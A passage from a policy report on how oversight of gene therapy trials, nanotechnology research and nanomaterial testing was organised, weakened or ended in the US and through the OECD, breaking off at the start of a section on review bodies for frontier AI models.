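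The study recommended that the NIH consider a new process that could also cover other new medical technologies, including nanotechnology, and keep the RAC until that process existed. The new process was to keep four of the RAC's functions: a public forum, wider discussion of social concerns, monitoring of adverse events across trials, and extra review of exceptional protocols.

### The changes of 2016 and 2019

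The NIH adopted the criteria in 2016. That June the RAC held one of its now-rare public reviews, for the first protocol to use immune cells edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

The selection rules changed in 2016, so the fall to 1 percent does not prove that only 1 percent of protocols needed public discussion. Until then, the RAC's own members could select a protocol. Afterwards, a local committee had to make the request and the NIH judged whether the protocol met the criteria, unless the director stepped in. One commenter on the NIH's next proposal suggested that RAC members would have chosen more protocols if they still could. The Institute of Medicine had wanted the change so that the RAC would no longer set its own workload. That was a reasonable concern, but the new arrangement depended on local committees recognising when a protocol was beyond their expertise.

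In August 2018 the NIH proposed to end the RAC's reviews altogether. It received 43 comments, few of them entirely for or against the plan. Most of the favourable comments supported ending duplicate reporting. Other commenters warned that local committees relied on the RAC's expertise, particularly for trials involving children, and that no other reviewer discussed protocols in public.

In its final notice of 26 April 2019, NIH (2019) replied that gene transfer no longer needed more oversight than other clinical research. Researchers were sending protocols, amendments, annual reports and adverse events to both agencies. NIH added that doubting whether IBCs could manage without the RAC "undermines the authority of the IBC". This answer is weak because the critics were questioning the committees' expertise, not their authority. The better argument was that IBCs already handled most protocols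 without public RAC review.

From that day the NIH stopped registering gene transfer protocols and accepting safety reports about patients, though laboratory accidents still had to be reported. The NIH left GeMCRIS online but stopped updating it. Some of these changes went well beyond what the Institute of Medicine had recommended five years earlier. The Institute had wanted the NIH to keep registering every protocol and looking for adverse events across trials, the part of the system that Gelsinger's death had most clearly shown to be necessary.

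### NExTRAC and its last meeting

The NIH renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). Its job was to advise the NIH director on new biotechnologies in general, without reviewing individual trials. Its reports covered topics such as personal health data and gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would.

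During the consultation, some people had objected to removing the committee's duties from the Guidelines and leaving them only in its charter, because they thought this would make the committee less protected. The NIH replied that this was normal for a committee that an agency creates at its own discretion. The objectors had a point, because the NIH had published its plan and answered comments before amending the Guidelines in 2019. But the Guidelines would have offered only limited protection, since the NIH can amend them too.

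In May 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed NExTRAC's members to tell them that the committee was closing. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, found that the federal database of advisory committees recorded the closure in June as a cost-cutting measure. The health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees that year, so the decision was probably not a judgement on NExTRAC's own work. The savings were small, since the committee's charter, on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, estimates its annual cost at about $420,000, including staff.

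On 4 September Bhattacharya signed a notice that re-established the committee and declared its work to be in the public interest (NIH, *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations*, 2025). The NIH filed a new two-year charter on 24 September, five days before the committee met. NExTRAC still had a report to finish and probably needed the charter to meet legally.

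The committee met online for two hours on 29 September. The agenda, NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) Virtual Meeting* (2025), begins with recognition of the committee's accomplishments. The members then discussed a draft report on involving the public in the design of clinical research. According to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Bhattacharya praised their work for addressing a top priority, rebuilding public trust, and this confused members who knew it was their last meeting. He promised that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what they were. The charter does not expire until September 2027, so on paper the NIH could reconvene the committee.

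### The dispute over what was lost

Stephanie Solomon Cargill, a bioethicist at Albany Medical College, argued that the 2019 changes had removed national guidance, monitoring and review all at once. In *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies* (2026), published after her death, she tested the new system on xenotransplantation, the transplant of animal organs or tissue into people. An animal virus could infect the patient and then spread to family members or nurses, who may not have agreed to that risk.

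NExTRAC had named xenotransplantation as a possible subject at its first meeting but never took it up. Cargill thought xenotransplantation met the committee's own test for public discussion. She also objected that local committees had lost a source of expert help. She recommended standing national review rather than fixed regulations, which she thought too inflexible for technologies whose risks nobody yet understands.

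Cargill also noted that James Wilson, who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, welcomed the RAC's retirement in a 2018 article called "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done". Few people knew more about gene therapy than Wilson, and his history does not make him wrong. But he was one of the researchers the committee had overseen, so his approval is weak evidence that the public no longer needed it.

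Gostin, who had chaired the 2014 study, answered Cargill in his commentary with Alexandra Finch. They point out that gene therapy is now an established field and that the FDA has approved dozens of cell and gene therapy products. They also defend NExTRAC against part of the criticism, noting that the committee had acknowledged that more technologies would meet its test than it could discuss, had limited money, and met only about twice a year.

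Finch and Gostin largely agree with Cargill, however, that a public forum is needed. The FDA can judge whether a pig organ is safe enough to test, but it has no power to weigh objections based on values, and local committees have little capacity to do so. Finch and Gostin want a reformed NExTRAC or a similar body, with enough money to meet continuously. They think it would be unlikely to slow research, because it would only advise.

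The case for ending duplicate review is strong for ordinary protocols. By 2019 most of them used familiar methods, and a second set of forms added work but little protection. Britain had also moved most of its gene therapy committee's duties to other reviewers, and drug developers reported that this saved time without affecting patient safety. They had an interest in saying so, but the Institute of Medicine's study reached a similar view of routine review.

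The argument is weaker for the RAC's public meetings, because the FDA reviews trials in private and normally publishes its assessments only after it licenses a product. The argument also doesn't justify abandoning GeMCRIS. The NIH could have let researchers send each safety report only to the FDA, then copied the relevant details into the public database. That would have ended the duplicate reporting and still let outsiders compare reactions across trials.

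## The advisory panel and coordinating groups for US nanotechnology

The US government never created an equivalent of the RAC for nanotechnology. Its nanotechnology committees reviewed a research programme as a whole, and scientists did not need their permission to make a new nanoparticle. Any influence these committees had should show in the agencies' research plans and budgets.

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000. It began with $422 million from Congress, when Japan and Germany were also investing in the field, according to *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) by the President's science advisers (PCAST). The NNI has no research budget of its own. Agencies such as the NIH and the Department of Energy pay for nanotechnology research out of their own funds, and the official NNI total is the sum of what they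 report. That total has reached nearly $47 billion since 2001, including the request for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026).

### The 2002 recommendation and the 2003 Act

The idea of a standing advisory board came from *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), an early outside review of the NNI by the National Research Council. The report recommended an independent board of leaders from industry and academia, possibly appointed by the White House science office. The board would advise the agencies on strategy, goals and management, and champion promising research that did not fit any one agency's mission. Its main purpose was to advance the research, and the recommendation did not mention risk.

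The same review criticised the NNI's work on the social effects of nanotechnology. The reviewers warned that without big changes, this part of the programme would be "a fancy title for a relatively straightforward educational initiative" aimed at university students. They proposed reserving extra money for agencies willing to study social effects. Most agencies had likewise resisted a programme of grants for small businesses until Congress made them set aside a fixed percentage of their budgets for it.

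Congress took up the idea of a board in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003, which also gave the NNI a basis in law. The U.S. Code lists seven matters for the new National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel to assess: scientific trends, progress, the need for revisions, the balance of funding, American leadership, management, and whether the programme adequately addresses "societal, ethical, legal, environmental, and workforce concerns". The Act also ordered a one-time study of responsible development, whose subjects included self-replicating machines and the enhancement of human intelligence.

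### The advisory panel

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, most advisory committees expire after two years unless someone renews them, but Congress exempted the nanotechnology panel from this rule. But it also let the President designate an existing body instead of establishing a new panel. In 2004 President Bush gave the job to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises on all areas of science policy, so the independent board of 2002 became an extra duty for a general council.

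PCAST's members are mostly senior people from large companies and universities, which fits the Act's statement that members should come primarily from academia and industry. The Act also lists the subjects on which members should be qualified to advise, from research to commercial use "or societal and ethical concerns". Because the list uses "or", a panel with no specialist in ethics or toxicology would still comply.

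PCAST made up for its lack of specialists in different ways. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reports that about 40 outside advisers answered written questionnaires for the 2005 and 2008 assessments, but the published assessments did not name them. In 2010, named outside experts joined three PCAST members in a working group. The 2023 working group had four members, all from PCAST. The chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA and the chief executive of its rival AMD led it, and the other two members were a 3M executive and a chemical engineer from MIT.

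The panel's only power was to send recommendations to the President and Congress. The Act originally required an assessment at least every two fiscal years. Congress relaxed this to every four in 2017, but the next assessment came six years after the previous one.

### The groups inside the government

Federal officials did most of the regular work. Their main committee is the Nanoscale Science, Engineering, and Technology Subcommittee (NSET), part of the council through which the White House coordinates science policy. PCAST credits the 2003 Act with establishing NSET, but the subcommittee must be older, because the National Research Council addressed most of its 2002 recommendations to NSET. Representatives of the participating agencies sit on the subcommittee and write a strategic plan for the NNI and an annual report on its budget.

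In 2003 NSET created a working group on Nanotechnology Environmental and Health Implications (NEHI). By 2008 it included 16 agencies, some that funded research and some that regulated products or workplaces. Its members compared research plans, arranged joint projects and chose priorities for research on how nanomaterials affect the environment, health and safety (EHS). But as GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) explains, NEHI could not order an agency to study a particular risk or to spend enough on it.

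The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office provides the staff, prepares documents for NSET, runs the NNI's website and deals with the public. The agencies fund it, and in 2020 they had also lent it its director and deputy director, according to the office itself. The law also requires the office to promote the early use of nanotechnology by government and American industry.

The National Academies provide a separate outside review, which the Act first required every three years and now requires every four. A temporary committee writes each review. These committees are more independent than the government's own groups, but not completely, because the director of the coordination office arranges the contract and the review covers, among other things, that office's performance.

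### Spending on safety research

*Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI* quotes a letter that several senators sent to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the mid-2000s. They were "extremely concerned" that the NNI's EHS research was not getting enough attention or money, and that it was hard to find out how much money it got.

The table combines the GAO's figures for 2006 to 2010 with the latest figures from the National Science and Technology Council. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The latest figures are for "responsible development", which also includes research on ethical and social questions, so the amount for EHS research alone is probably smaller.

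| Fiscal year | What agencies reported | Amount | Share of NNI budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EHS research | $37.7 million | 3% |
| 2007 | EHS research | $48.3 million | 3% |
| 2008 | EHS research | $67.9 million | 4% |
| 2009 | EHS research | $74.5 million | 4% |
| 2010 | EHS research | $90.2 million | 5% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
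| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The GAO checked the 2006 figure by reading the descriptions of 119 projects that five agencies had counted as safety research. Twenty-two of them, worth about $7 million, were mainly about something else. Many explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals, rather than whether nanoparticles are harmful. Officials had put the projects in the safety category because no other category fitted better. The total also left out some relevant work by agencies that do not normally fund research.

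When the GAO repeated its review for 2010, it had doubts about 43 of 236 projects, worth about $15 million. Subtracting the doubtful projects from both years leaves roughly $31 million in 2006 and $75 million in 2010, so spending did rise, even though the totals were too high. A small part of the increase came from the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose spending the NNI did not report before 2009. The largest increases were at the NIH and the EPA.

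It is hard to say how much of this increase the committees caused. NEHI was setting priorities during these years, but senators were also asking questions, and more nanotechnology products were going on sale. The GAO's own experience suggests that a reviewer without power over budgets could easily be ignored. In 2008 it recommended clearer instructions on which projects to count as safety research. The White House science office generally agreed with the findings, but the GAO later closed the recommendation as "not implemented" because nobody had issued new guidance.

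The later decline is clearer at the EPA than in the totals, because the change of categories matters less there. The EPA reported $17.1 million of EHS research in 2010. In 2024 its entire nanotechnology budget was $4.3 million, and for 2026 the President requested $2.8 million. The same request contained no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers to workers and had $10.5 million in 2024. The request would cut responsible development by about two-thirds and the NNI as a whole by about one-third from 2025 levels, but Congress decides what agencies receive.

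### The federal safety strategy

NEHI's main product was a strategy for EHS research, first published in 2008. The coordination office asked the National Research Council to review it. In their 2009 report, the reviewers said the document gave a useful account of what agencies were already doing but was not a strategy, because it lacked clear goals, a plan for reaching them and a way to tell whether the research was making progress.

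The agencies published a new version of the strategy in 2011, which gave the NNI its first criteria for choosing which materials to prioritize. In 2010 agencies had most often studied carbon nanotubes, nanosilver and nanoscale titanium dioxide, but they had not agreed on these as joint priorities. The GAO asked 223 researchers, company staff and others outside the federal government about the strategy. Of the 138 who completed the questionnaire, most called the strategy somewhat or very effective at addressing research needs. The GAO had chosen people who knew the field or had dealt with the NNI, so their answers may not represent everyone with an interest in nanotechnology.

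The new strategy still had no measurable targets with deadlines and no estimate of what the research would cost. The GAO recommended adding both in 2012. Four years later an NNI official told the GAO that there were no public targets with deadlines beyond what was in two earlier planning documents, and no cost estimates. The GAO closed these recommendations as "not implemented" too. Outside criticism improved the plan but did not make any agency responsible for carrying it out.

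### The Centers for Nanotechnology in Society

From 2005 to 2015, the National Science Foundation spent more than $23 million on two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They were the NNI's most substantial response to the 2002 complaint. Social scientists there studied public attitudes, the history of the field and how societies might prepare for new technologies. Together the centers received only a little over $2 million a year, while the agencies spent more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology for most of that decade.

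The Arizona group also placed social scientists and humanities scholars in laboratories, where they regularly asked researchers why they were choosing a particular material or method. This was probably the part of the NNI most likely to change an experiment directly, because researchers could still change their plans when these conversations took place. But the laboratories took part voluntarily, and the visitors had no authority over them. Much of the evidence that researchers changed their practices comes from the scholars who ran the conversations.

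### Promoting a technology and studying its risks

One argument for these arrangements is that nanotechnology varies widely. Sunscreens, computer chips and cancer drugs can all contain nanoscale structures but have little else in common. The GAO noted in 2012 that nanomaterials were too varied to generalise about how they would behave, although scientists could assess particular uses. A national committee that had to approve every experiment would have spent much of its time on harmless ones and delayed a young field. Coordination took fewer resources and let existing regulators learn from one another.

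There is some evidence that the coordination worked. In 2008 the GAO found it generally effective, and officials credited NEHI's stable and expert membership. In 2023 representatives of 12 agencies told PCAST that NSET's great strength was bringing together agencies that would not otherwise have talked, and that other interagency groups with less staff support were less effective. This praise came mostly from the people running the system, though they were also in a good position to know whether the meetings helped.

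Coordination helps less if regulators cannot act on what they learn. The GAO described several gaps in their powers and information. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could not require approval before a product went on sale. The EPA's rules on reporting chemicals applied only above certain quantities, which a nanomaterial might never reach. Food companies could use nanomaterials in some ingredients without the FDA knowing. NEHI could discuss these problems, but solving them required new rules or laws, and attempts to get information from companies also ran into problems.

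Critics also objected that the NNI was both promoting nanotechnology and overseeing research on its risks. In 2012 another National Research Council committee raised this concern and pointed out that nobody in the NNI had the authority to direct the safety budget. Congress had separated similar roles in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

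The NNI's own documents give the critics some support. The 2026 budget supplement states that work on safety and ethics builds public confidence and regulatory certainty, which "speeds laboratory discoveries to market". That may well be true, but wanting to bring products to market faster is a poor reason to look for evidence that a profitable material is dangerous.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The fear of stifling a young field is a good argument against making scientists ask permission for each experiment, but it doesn't apply to a separate office with its own budget for safety research, which would not have to stop anyone's work. The critics have the better case on whether to fund such an office. The more likely harm was that safety research lost out whenever an agency had something it wanted to fund more, since there is little sign that officials suppressed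 awkward findings.

### The reviews of 2023 and 2025

In August 2023 PCAST recommended that the President work with Congress to end or substantially revise the 2003 Act. It argued that nanotechnology was now a mature field and "no longer needs the significant management required by the NNI". Funding had levelled off, and agencies increasingly treated nanotechnology as a tool for other purposes, such as better batteries or drugs. PCAST suggested ending the annual budget supplement and the compulsory reviews, which could cost $1.5 million to $2 million each, but it wanted NSET to continue.

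The NIH had made a similar argument against the RAC, with better reason, because the FDA was already reviewing gene therapy trials. PCAST judged maturity by the amount of money, the number of projects and publications, and how widely other fields used nanotechnology. None of these measures how well scientists understand the risks. PCAST also reported that the Consumer Product Safety Commission expected the number of consumer products containing nanomaterials to increase considerably by 2027, so more people would be exposed to these materials.

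None of PCAST's three recommendations concerned safety or ethics, even though the Act requires the panel to assess both. A failure to consult the right people does not explain the omission, since ten of the 25 outside experts it consulted worked or had worked at agencies responsible for the safety of workers, consumers, medicines or the environment.

The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the law. Its committee of 13 recommended that Congress renew the NNI within two years under a new name, the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure. The programme would then concentrate on instruments, laboratories open to outside users, and trained staff. The committee worried that funding for nanotechnology was especially vulnerable because no single agency or scientific discipline would defend it.

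Both reviews agreed that nanotechnology had become part of many other fields, but PCAST concluded that it needed less special management and the Academies that it needed a stronger advocate. The Academies' committee had expertise in health, safety and risk assessment, but its assigned subject was infrastructure, and none of its six main recommendations dealt with risk either.

### Which bodies still function

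Congress had not followed either recommendation by April 2026, when the agencies published another of the annual supplements that PCAST had wanted to end.

| Body | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|
| NSET | Produced the budget supplement of April 2026 |
| NEHI | Listed in that supplement as still helping agencies coordinate, including on safety databases |
| Coordination office | Still supports NSET, a student network and joint safety research groups with Europe |
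| National Academies review | Published in May 2025, with the next due around 2029 |
| Advisory panel | Last assessment in August 2023, with the next due by August 2027 |

The government's own groups are therefore still working, but safety agencies seem to have a smaller role in leading them. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* lists three co-chairs of NSET in its front pages, including one from NIOSH. The 2026 edition lists two, one from the White House science office and one from the Department of Energy. The 2025 edition also names a director and a deputy director of the coordination office, while the 2026 edition names only a staff member of that office who serves as NSET's secretary. Either post may still be filled, since the 2026 edition may just list fewer people.

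NEHI's members are also turning to particles that nobody makes on purpose, such as tiny fragments of plastic and the fumes from 3D printers. They can study these with methods developed for engineered nanomaterials. NIOSH researchers, for example, adapted techniques for examining carbon nanotubes so they could identify plastic particles in human tissue. Earlier spending on safety is still producing useful results, even as the budget for new work shrinks.

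The advisory panel is harder to judge. It exists only when a president assigns the role, as presidents did in 2004, 2019 and 2021, and the Act sets no penalty for a late assessment. A president cannot abolish the legal requirement for a panel without Congress, whereas the NIH director could close the RAC's successor by administrative decision. But a president can leave the panel with very little to do, and the next assessment will not be overdue until August 2027.

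## Reporting schemes for nanomaterials and the OECD working party

Regulators had gaps in their knowledge of nanomaterials, so they had to ask the companies that made and used them. Britain did so in 2006 and the United States in 2008, both through voluntary reporting schemes.

### The British and American voluntary schemes

Britain's environment department, Defra, wanted to know whether existing controls were adequate for engineered nanomaterials. Defra (2006) said this was hard to judge because there was "very little evidence" about the risks. In September 2006 it launched a scheme, planned to run for two years, that invited companies and university researchers to send in what they knew about the physical properties and toxicity of the materials they worked with. The minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible take part, according to Chemistry World's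 *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

Defra's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials drew few submissions. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that Defra had six by April 2007, two of them from universities, and believed that others were on the way. The total reached nine that December, stalled for months and ended at 11, still with only two from universities. Some organisations may not have understood what Defra wanted. Technology Law Source's *DEFRA voluntary reporting* (2008) quotes a progress report recommending that the scheme's aims and data requirements "be more clearly articulated".

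The EPA opened its own scheme in January 2008, after contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. It had two parts. In the basic part, companies sent in existing information on each material's properties, hazards and uses, people's exposure to it, and the precautions they took. In the second part, they would work with the EPA on new safety tests.

By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had reported 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Four companies had agreed to the deeper testing, all for carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms) or another carbon nanoparticle.

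To estimate how many nanomaterials had gone unreported, the EPA compared the reports with a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products. Across the three sources, it found 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported 28 of them, and 13 of those only as research materials. One chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, so the share of individual materials reported was lower still. The EPA concluded that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the materials likely to be on sale. This figure is rough because the catalogue included foreign suppliers and did not separate research samples from commercial products, so the true coverage may have been somewhat better.

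The EPA called the programme successful so far because the agency had learned a good deal about uses and precautions in less than a year. But very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, the information the agency needed most. The EPA also acknowledged that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

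Companies also had a legal reason not to report. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA before commercially producing a chemical that is not on the official inventory. The EPA treats a nanoscale form as the same chemical if its molecules are the same, so nanoscale titanium dioxide is not new, but a carbon nanotube is. The law firm Hunton (2008) warned clients that taking part in the scheme could draw attention to their existing violations. The warning was fair, because the EPA found 18 reported materials that might count as new chemicals and used what it learned to follow up with several companies that needed to file notices.

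### The compulsory rule of 2017

Canada turned to compulsory reporting in January 2009 (Schmidt, 2009, *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*). The US EPA published its reporting rule eight years later, in January 2017, and put it into effect that August.

EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report a material's identity, production volume, manufacturing methods, uses and human exposure, along with any existing health and safety data. They must report once for each form they already make, and again before making a new form. The rule covers only materials whose small size gives them a special property that is a reason for making them that small.

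The EPA had to define a new form so that ordinary variation between batches would not count. Suppose a company makes a powder with a surface area of 50 square metres per gram and a standard deviation of 5. A version with 85 square metres per gram is seven standard deviations higher. It would count as new if the company had changed its process to alter the material and the average particle size had also shifted by more than seven standard deviations. A different shape or coating also counts as a new form.

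Failing to report was now a violation for companies covered by the rule. But the exemptions are broad and include companies with annual sales below $11 million, small quantities made only for research, and anything already reported under the voluntary scheme. The rule does not require new tests or give the EPA approval authority. The EPA estimated that it would cost industry about $28 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that.

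By May 2025 the EPA had received 90 notifications, only one of them in the previous 12 months, according to OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026). Oddly, the compulsory rule produced fewer reports in almost eight years than the voluntary scheme had produced in one. The exemptions explain part of this, since many of the materials in the voluntary scheme existed only for research. It is hard to tell from the total whether some companies are also ignoring the rule.

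The older requirement to notify the EPA about new chemicals has had more effect. Since 2005 the agency has reviewed almost 300 such notices for nanomaterials. It has let companies make these materials only under conditions, such as protective equipment for workers, no releases into rivers or lakes, and no uses beyond those in the notice. It imposes these limits because it has too little data to judge the risks, so here the burden of uncertainty falls on the company. Companies making nanotubes have therefore been formally required to change their practices, while those making nanoscale titanium dioxide have mostly only had to fill in a form.

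### What people did in laboratories

These schemes reached very few of the people who handle nanomaterials in research. The best-known evidence on how these researchers worked comes from an online survey by Balas and colleagues at the University of Zaragoza in Spain, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in February 2010. Of the 240 researchers around the world who responded, nearly half said that their institution had no rules for handling nanomaterials, and another 27 percent did not know whether it had any, according to Chemistry World's *Many researchers working with nanomaterials use inadequate protection, if any at all*.

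In the same survey, 22 percent of researchers said particles could get into the air during their work, about a quarter were unsure, and the rest said no. The researchers who said yes had no better laboratory equipment than those who said no, and nearly 40 percent had inadequate protection or none. They were twice as likely to wear a face mask, but two-thirds still wore no mask or one without a filter.

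The findings on waste are less clear. Eighty-one percent of respondents thought nanomaterial waste should count as hazardous until shown otherwise, while 85 percent handled it like chemical waste or took no special steps. Many laboratories already treat chemical waste as hazardous, so some respondents may have been handling nanomaterial waste the way they thought it should be handled.

The survey's respondents may not have been typical. Samuel Halim, who ran a Swiss nanomaterials company, told Chemistry World that researchers were more careful than the survey suggested. Nanowerk's *Questionable safety practices in nanotechnology labs around the world* (2010) adds that no exposure limits were widely accepted at the time, so good practice was hard to define. Even so, the finding about rules is probably the most reliable one, because a researcher who does not know whether rules exist cannot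 be following them deliberately.

An earlier survey covered mainly companies. In the summer of 2006, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, invited about 337 organisations in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia to take part, and 64 did, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Reports suggest new safety procedures*. Conti and colleagues (2008) found the organisations through referrals, websites and conference lists, which probably favoured well-connected ones. According to Science News, the participants were concerned that nanomaterials carried special risks but mostly used the same precautions as for ordinary chemicals.

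Specific rules were lacking partly because of the amount of work involved. The Swiss university EPFL had about 100 laboratories that used nanomaterials in more than 300 processes. Assessing each process by the usual industrial methods would have taken about 2,000 working days, according to *Management of nanomaterials safety in research environment*. In the United States, NIOSH published *General Safe Practices for Working with Engineered Nanomaterials in Research Laboratories* in May 2012. It later commissioned a survey to learn whether its advice was reaching companies. *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational Health and Safety* (Neu-Baker, Eastlake and Hodson, 2022) reports that only 45 organisations in the United States and Canada completed the survey in 2019. That is too few to describe the industry as a whole.

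### Was the hazard simply low?

Perhaps companies ignored the voluntary schemes because their materials were not very dangerous. According to Bosso's *Settling into the midstream* (2016), officials at the US coordination office argued in 2010 that the risk was "essentially theoretical" and should be weighed against the benefits. The office's deputy director, Sally Tinkle, said in *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products* (2011) that nanomaterials had caused no known acute health problems. Jesús Santamaría, who led the Zaragoza team, also thought most nanomaterials were no more dangerous than other chemicals already in use.

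They may well have been right about most materials. In *25 years of research and regulation*, Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025) find that metal and metal oxide particles are sometimes but not always more toxic at the nanoscale than at larger sizes. But an absence of acute illness is weak evidence against harm that builds up over years, and Santamaría's team noted that most published research had looked at acute effects.

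Low hazard is a less convincing explanation for the silence. The companies in the 2006 survey did not regard the question of hazard as settled. A company with reassuring test results would also have had good reason to submit them, yet the EPA received hardly any toxicity studies. In the Zaragoza survey, researchers who knew their particles could become airborne were no better equipped than the others, so perceived danger had only a limited effect on what they did.

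The four companies that volunteered for deeper testing lend the objection some support. All of them worked with carbon nanotubes or similar particles, which worried toxicologists more than most nanomaterials did. Companies with more familiar products may have seen little point in extra tests. However, nanotube makers already had to deal with the EPA under the rules on new chemicals, so volunteering may have been less of an added burden for them.

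The more likely explanation is that companies faced no consequences for not replying, while replying could expose them to legal trouble. The biotechnology companies that voluntarily followed the NIH Guidelines in the 1970s had at least expected Congress to act if they refused.

### How the OECD divided the testing

Toxicologists needed tests that worked on nanoparticles to find out whether the hazard really was low, but some of the standard tests did not. For example, toxicologists often predict whether a chemical will build up in animals by measuring how it divides between water and an oily liquid. The result is meaningless for nanoparticles because, unlike dissolved molecules, they do not settle into a stable balance between the two liquids.

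In September 2006 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that now has 38 member countries, set up the Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials to address this problem. The working party's members are government delegations, and some non-OECD countries, industry groups and animal-protection groups also take part. The EPA chaired it in its early years.

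In November 2007 the working party began dividing up the testing of a list of nanomaterials in commercial use or close to it. Governments and other sponsors each took responsibility for particular materials or tests. The United States, for instance, sponsored studies of how silver nanoparticles, cerium oxide, fullerenes and two kinds of carbon nanotube behave in the environment and affect wildlife. The list had 14 materials in 2008, but the final programme covered 11.

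The programme's main purpose was to find out whether the standard tests worked for nanomaterials. The OECD's earlier *Preliminary Review of OECD Test Guidelines for Their Applicability to Manufactured Nanomaterials* had found that many did, but that some were inadequate because laboratories could not yet reliably measure, deliver or track the particles. The OECD released the programme's results in June 2015, with data from more than 110 different tests, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The OECD concluded that the standard methods were mostly suitable. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then asked companies that had registered these substances to consider the new data and update their safety files where necessary, according to ECHA's *OECD releases new data on nanomaterials*.

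### The test guidelines and why companies use them

The working party identifies where a method is missing or unsuitable. A member country then proposes a project to a second committee, which manages all OECD guidelines for testing chemicals. These are the main guidelines for nanomaterials so far.

| Guideline | What laboratories measure | Year completed |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | Whether particles stay dispersed in water like that found in nature | 2017 |
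| 412 and 413 (updated) | Harm from breathing in a substance for 28 or 90 days | 2018 |
| 124 | Surface area for a given volume of material | 2022 |
| 125 | Particle size and how much it varies | 2022 |
| 126 | How strongly particles repel water | 2023 |
| 127 | How much dust a powder gives off | 2026 |

The guidelines get much of their force from a binding 1981 OECD decision on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory follows an OECD guideline and the OECD's quality rules, the other participating countries must accept its data when they assess the chemical. A company that pays for an inhalation study in Germany does not have to repeat it for regulators in Japan. This gives companies a financial reason to use the agreed method and governments a reason to help write it. The decision does not cover OECD guidance documents, which give more general advice.

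The obligation to run a test comes from national or European law, not from mutual acceptance. The European Union changed its chemicals regulation in 2018 so that companies registering a substance must give separate information about its nanoscale forms, and the OECD guidelines describe how to produce it. The working party has no power over companies, but regulators who have that power use its methods. The guidelines matter much less under the American rule of 2017, which requires only data that companies already have or can reasonably obtain.

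### The working party in 2025 and 2026

The work is slow. In 2013 the United States proposed a guideline for measuring how fast nanomaterials dissolve in natural waters. The rate matters because a particle that dissolves quickly soon behaves like an ordinary chemical. Germany took over the project in 2020, and several laboratories tested the method in 2024. The OECD published a draft guideline (2025) for comment that September, and a second round of comments ran until 29 January 2026. Germany was aiming for adoption that year, 13 years after the proposal.

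The OECD completed 15 guidelines, guidance documents and studies for nanomaterials between 2017 and 2024 and had another 15 guidelines and guidance documents in progress, according to a report to its governing council (OECD, 2025). Ten of the 15 governments and authorities that answered its questionnaire, one of them the European Union, said the available methods still did not meet all their needs. The OECD says the pace of this work depends largely on how many experts and how much money individual countries provide. It published two more guidelines for nanomaterials in July 2026, including one on dust, according to the National Law Review's *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (2026).

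Since 2018 the working party has also covered "advanced materials", a broader group that includes more complex products than the original list. It held a workshop on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in November 2024. The OECD plans to wait ten years before its next full report on how countries are following its recommendations on nanomaterials, unless changes in the field justify an earlier one.

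## Review bodies for frontier AI that exist or have been proposed

The OECD working party has no power over companies, and neither do most of the bodies that review frontier AI. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires an American company to seek permission before releasing a frontier model. Government institutes and private evaluators test these models, mostly with access the companies grant voluntarily. The European Union's regulator can demand answers and impose fines. Members of Congress have proposed American bodies with similar or greater powers, but none of their bills has become law.

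### Government institutes and expert panels

| Body | What triggers review | Who does the work | What happens to a company that ignores it | Who can change or close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A company agrees to a test | Government staff | No legal penalty | The Secretary of Commerce |
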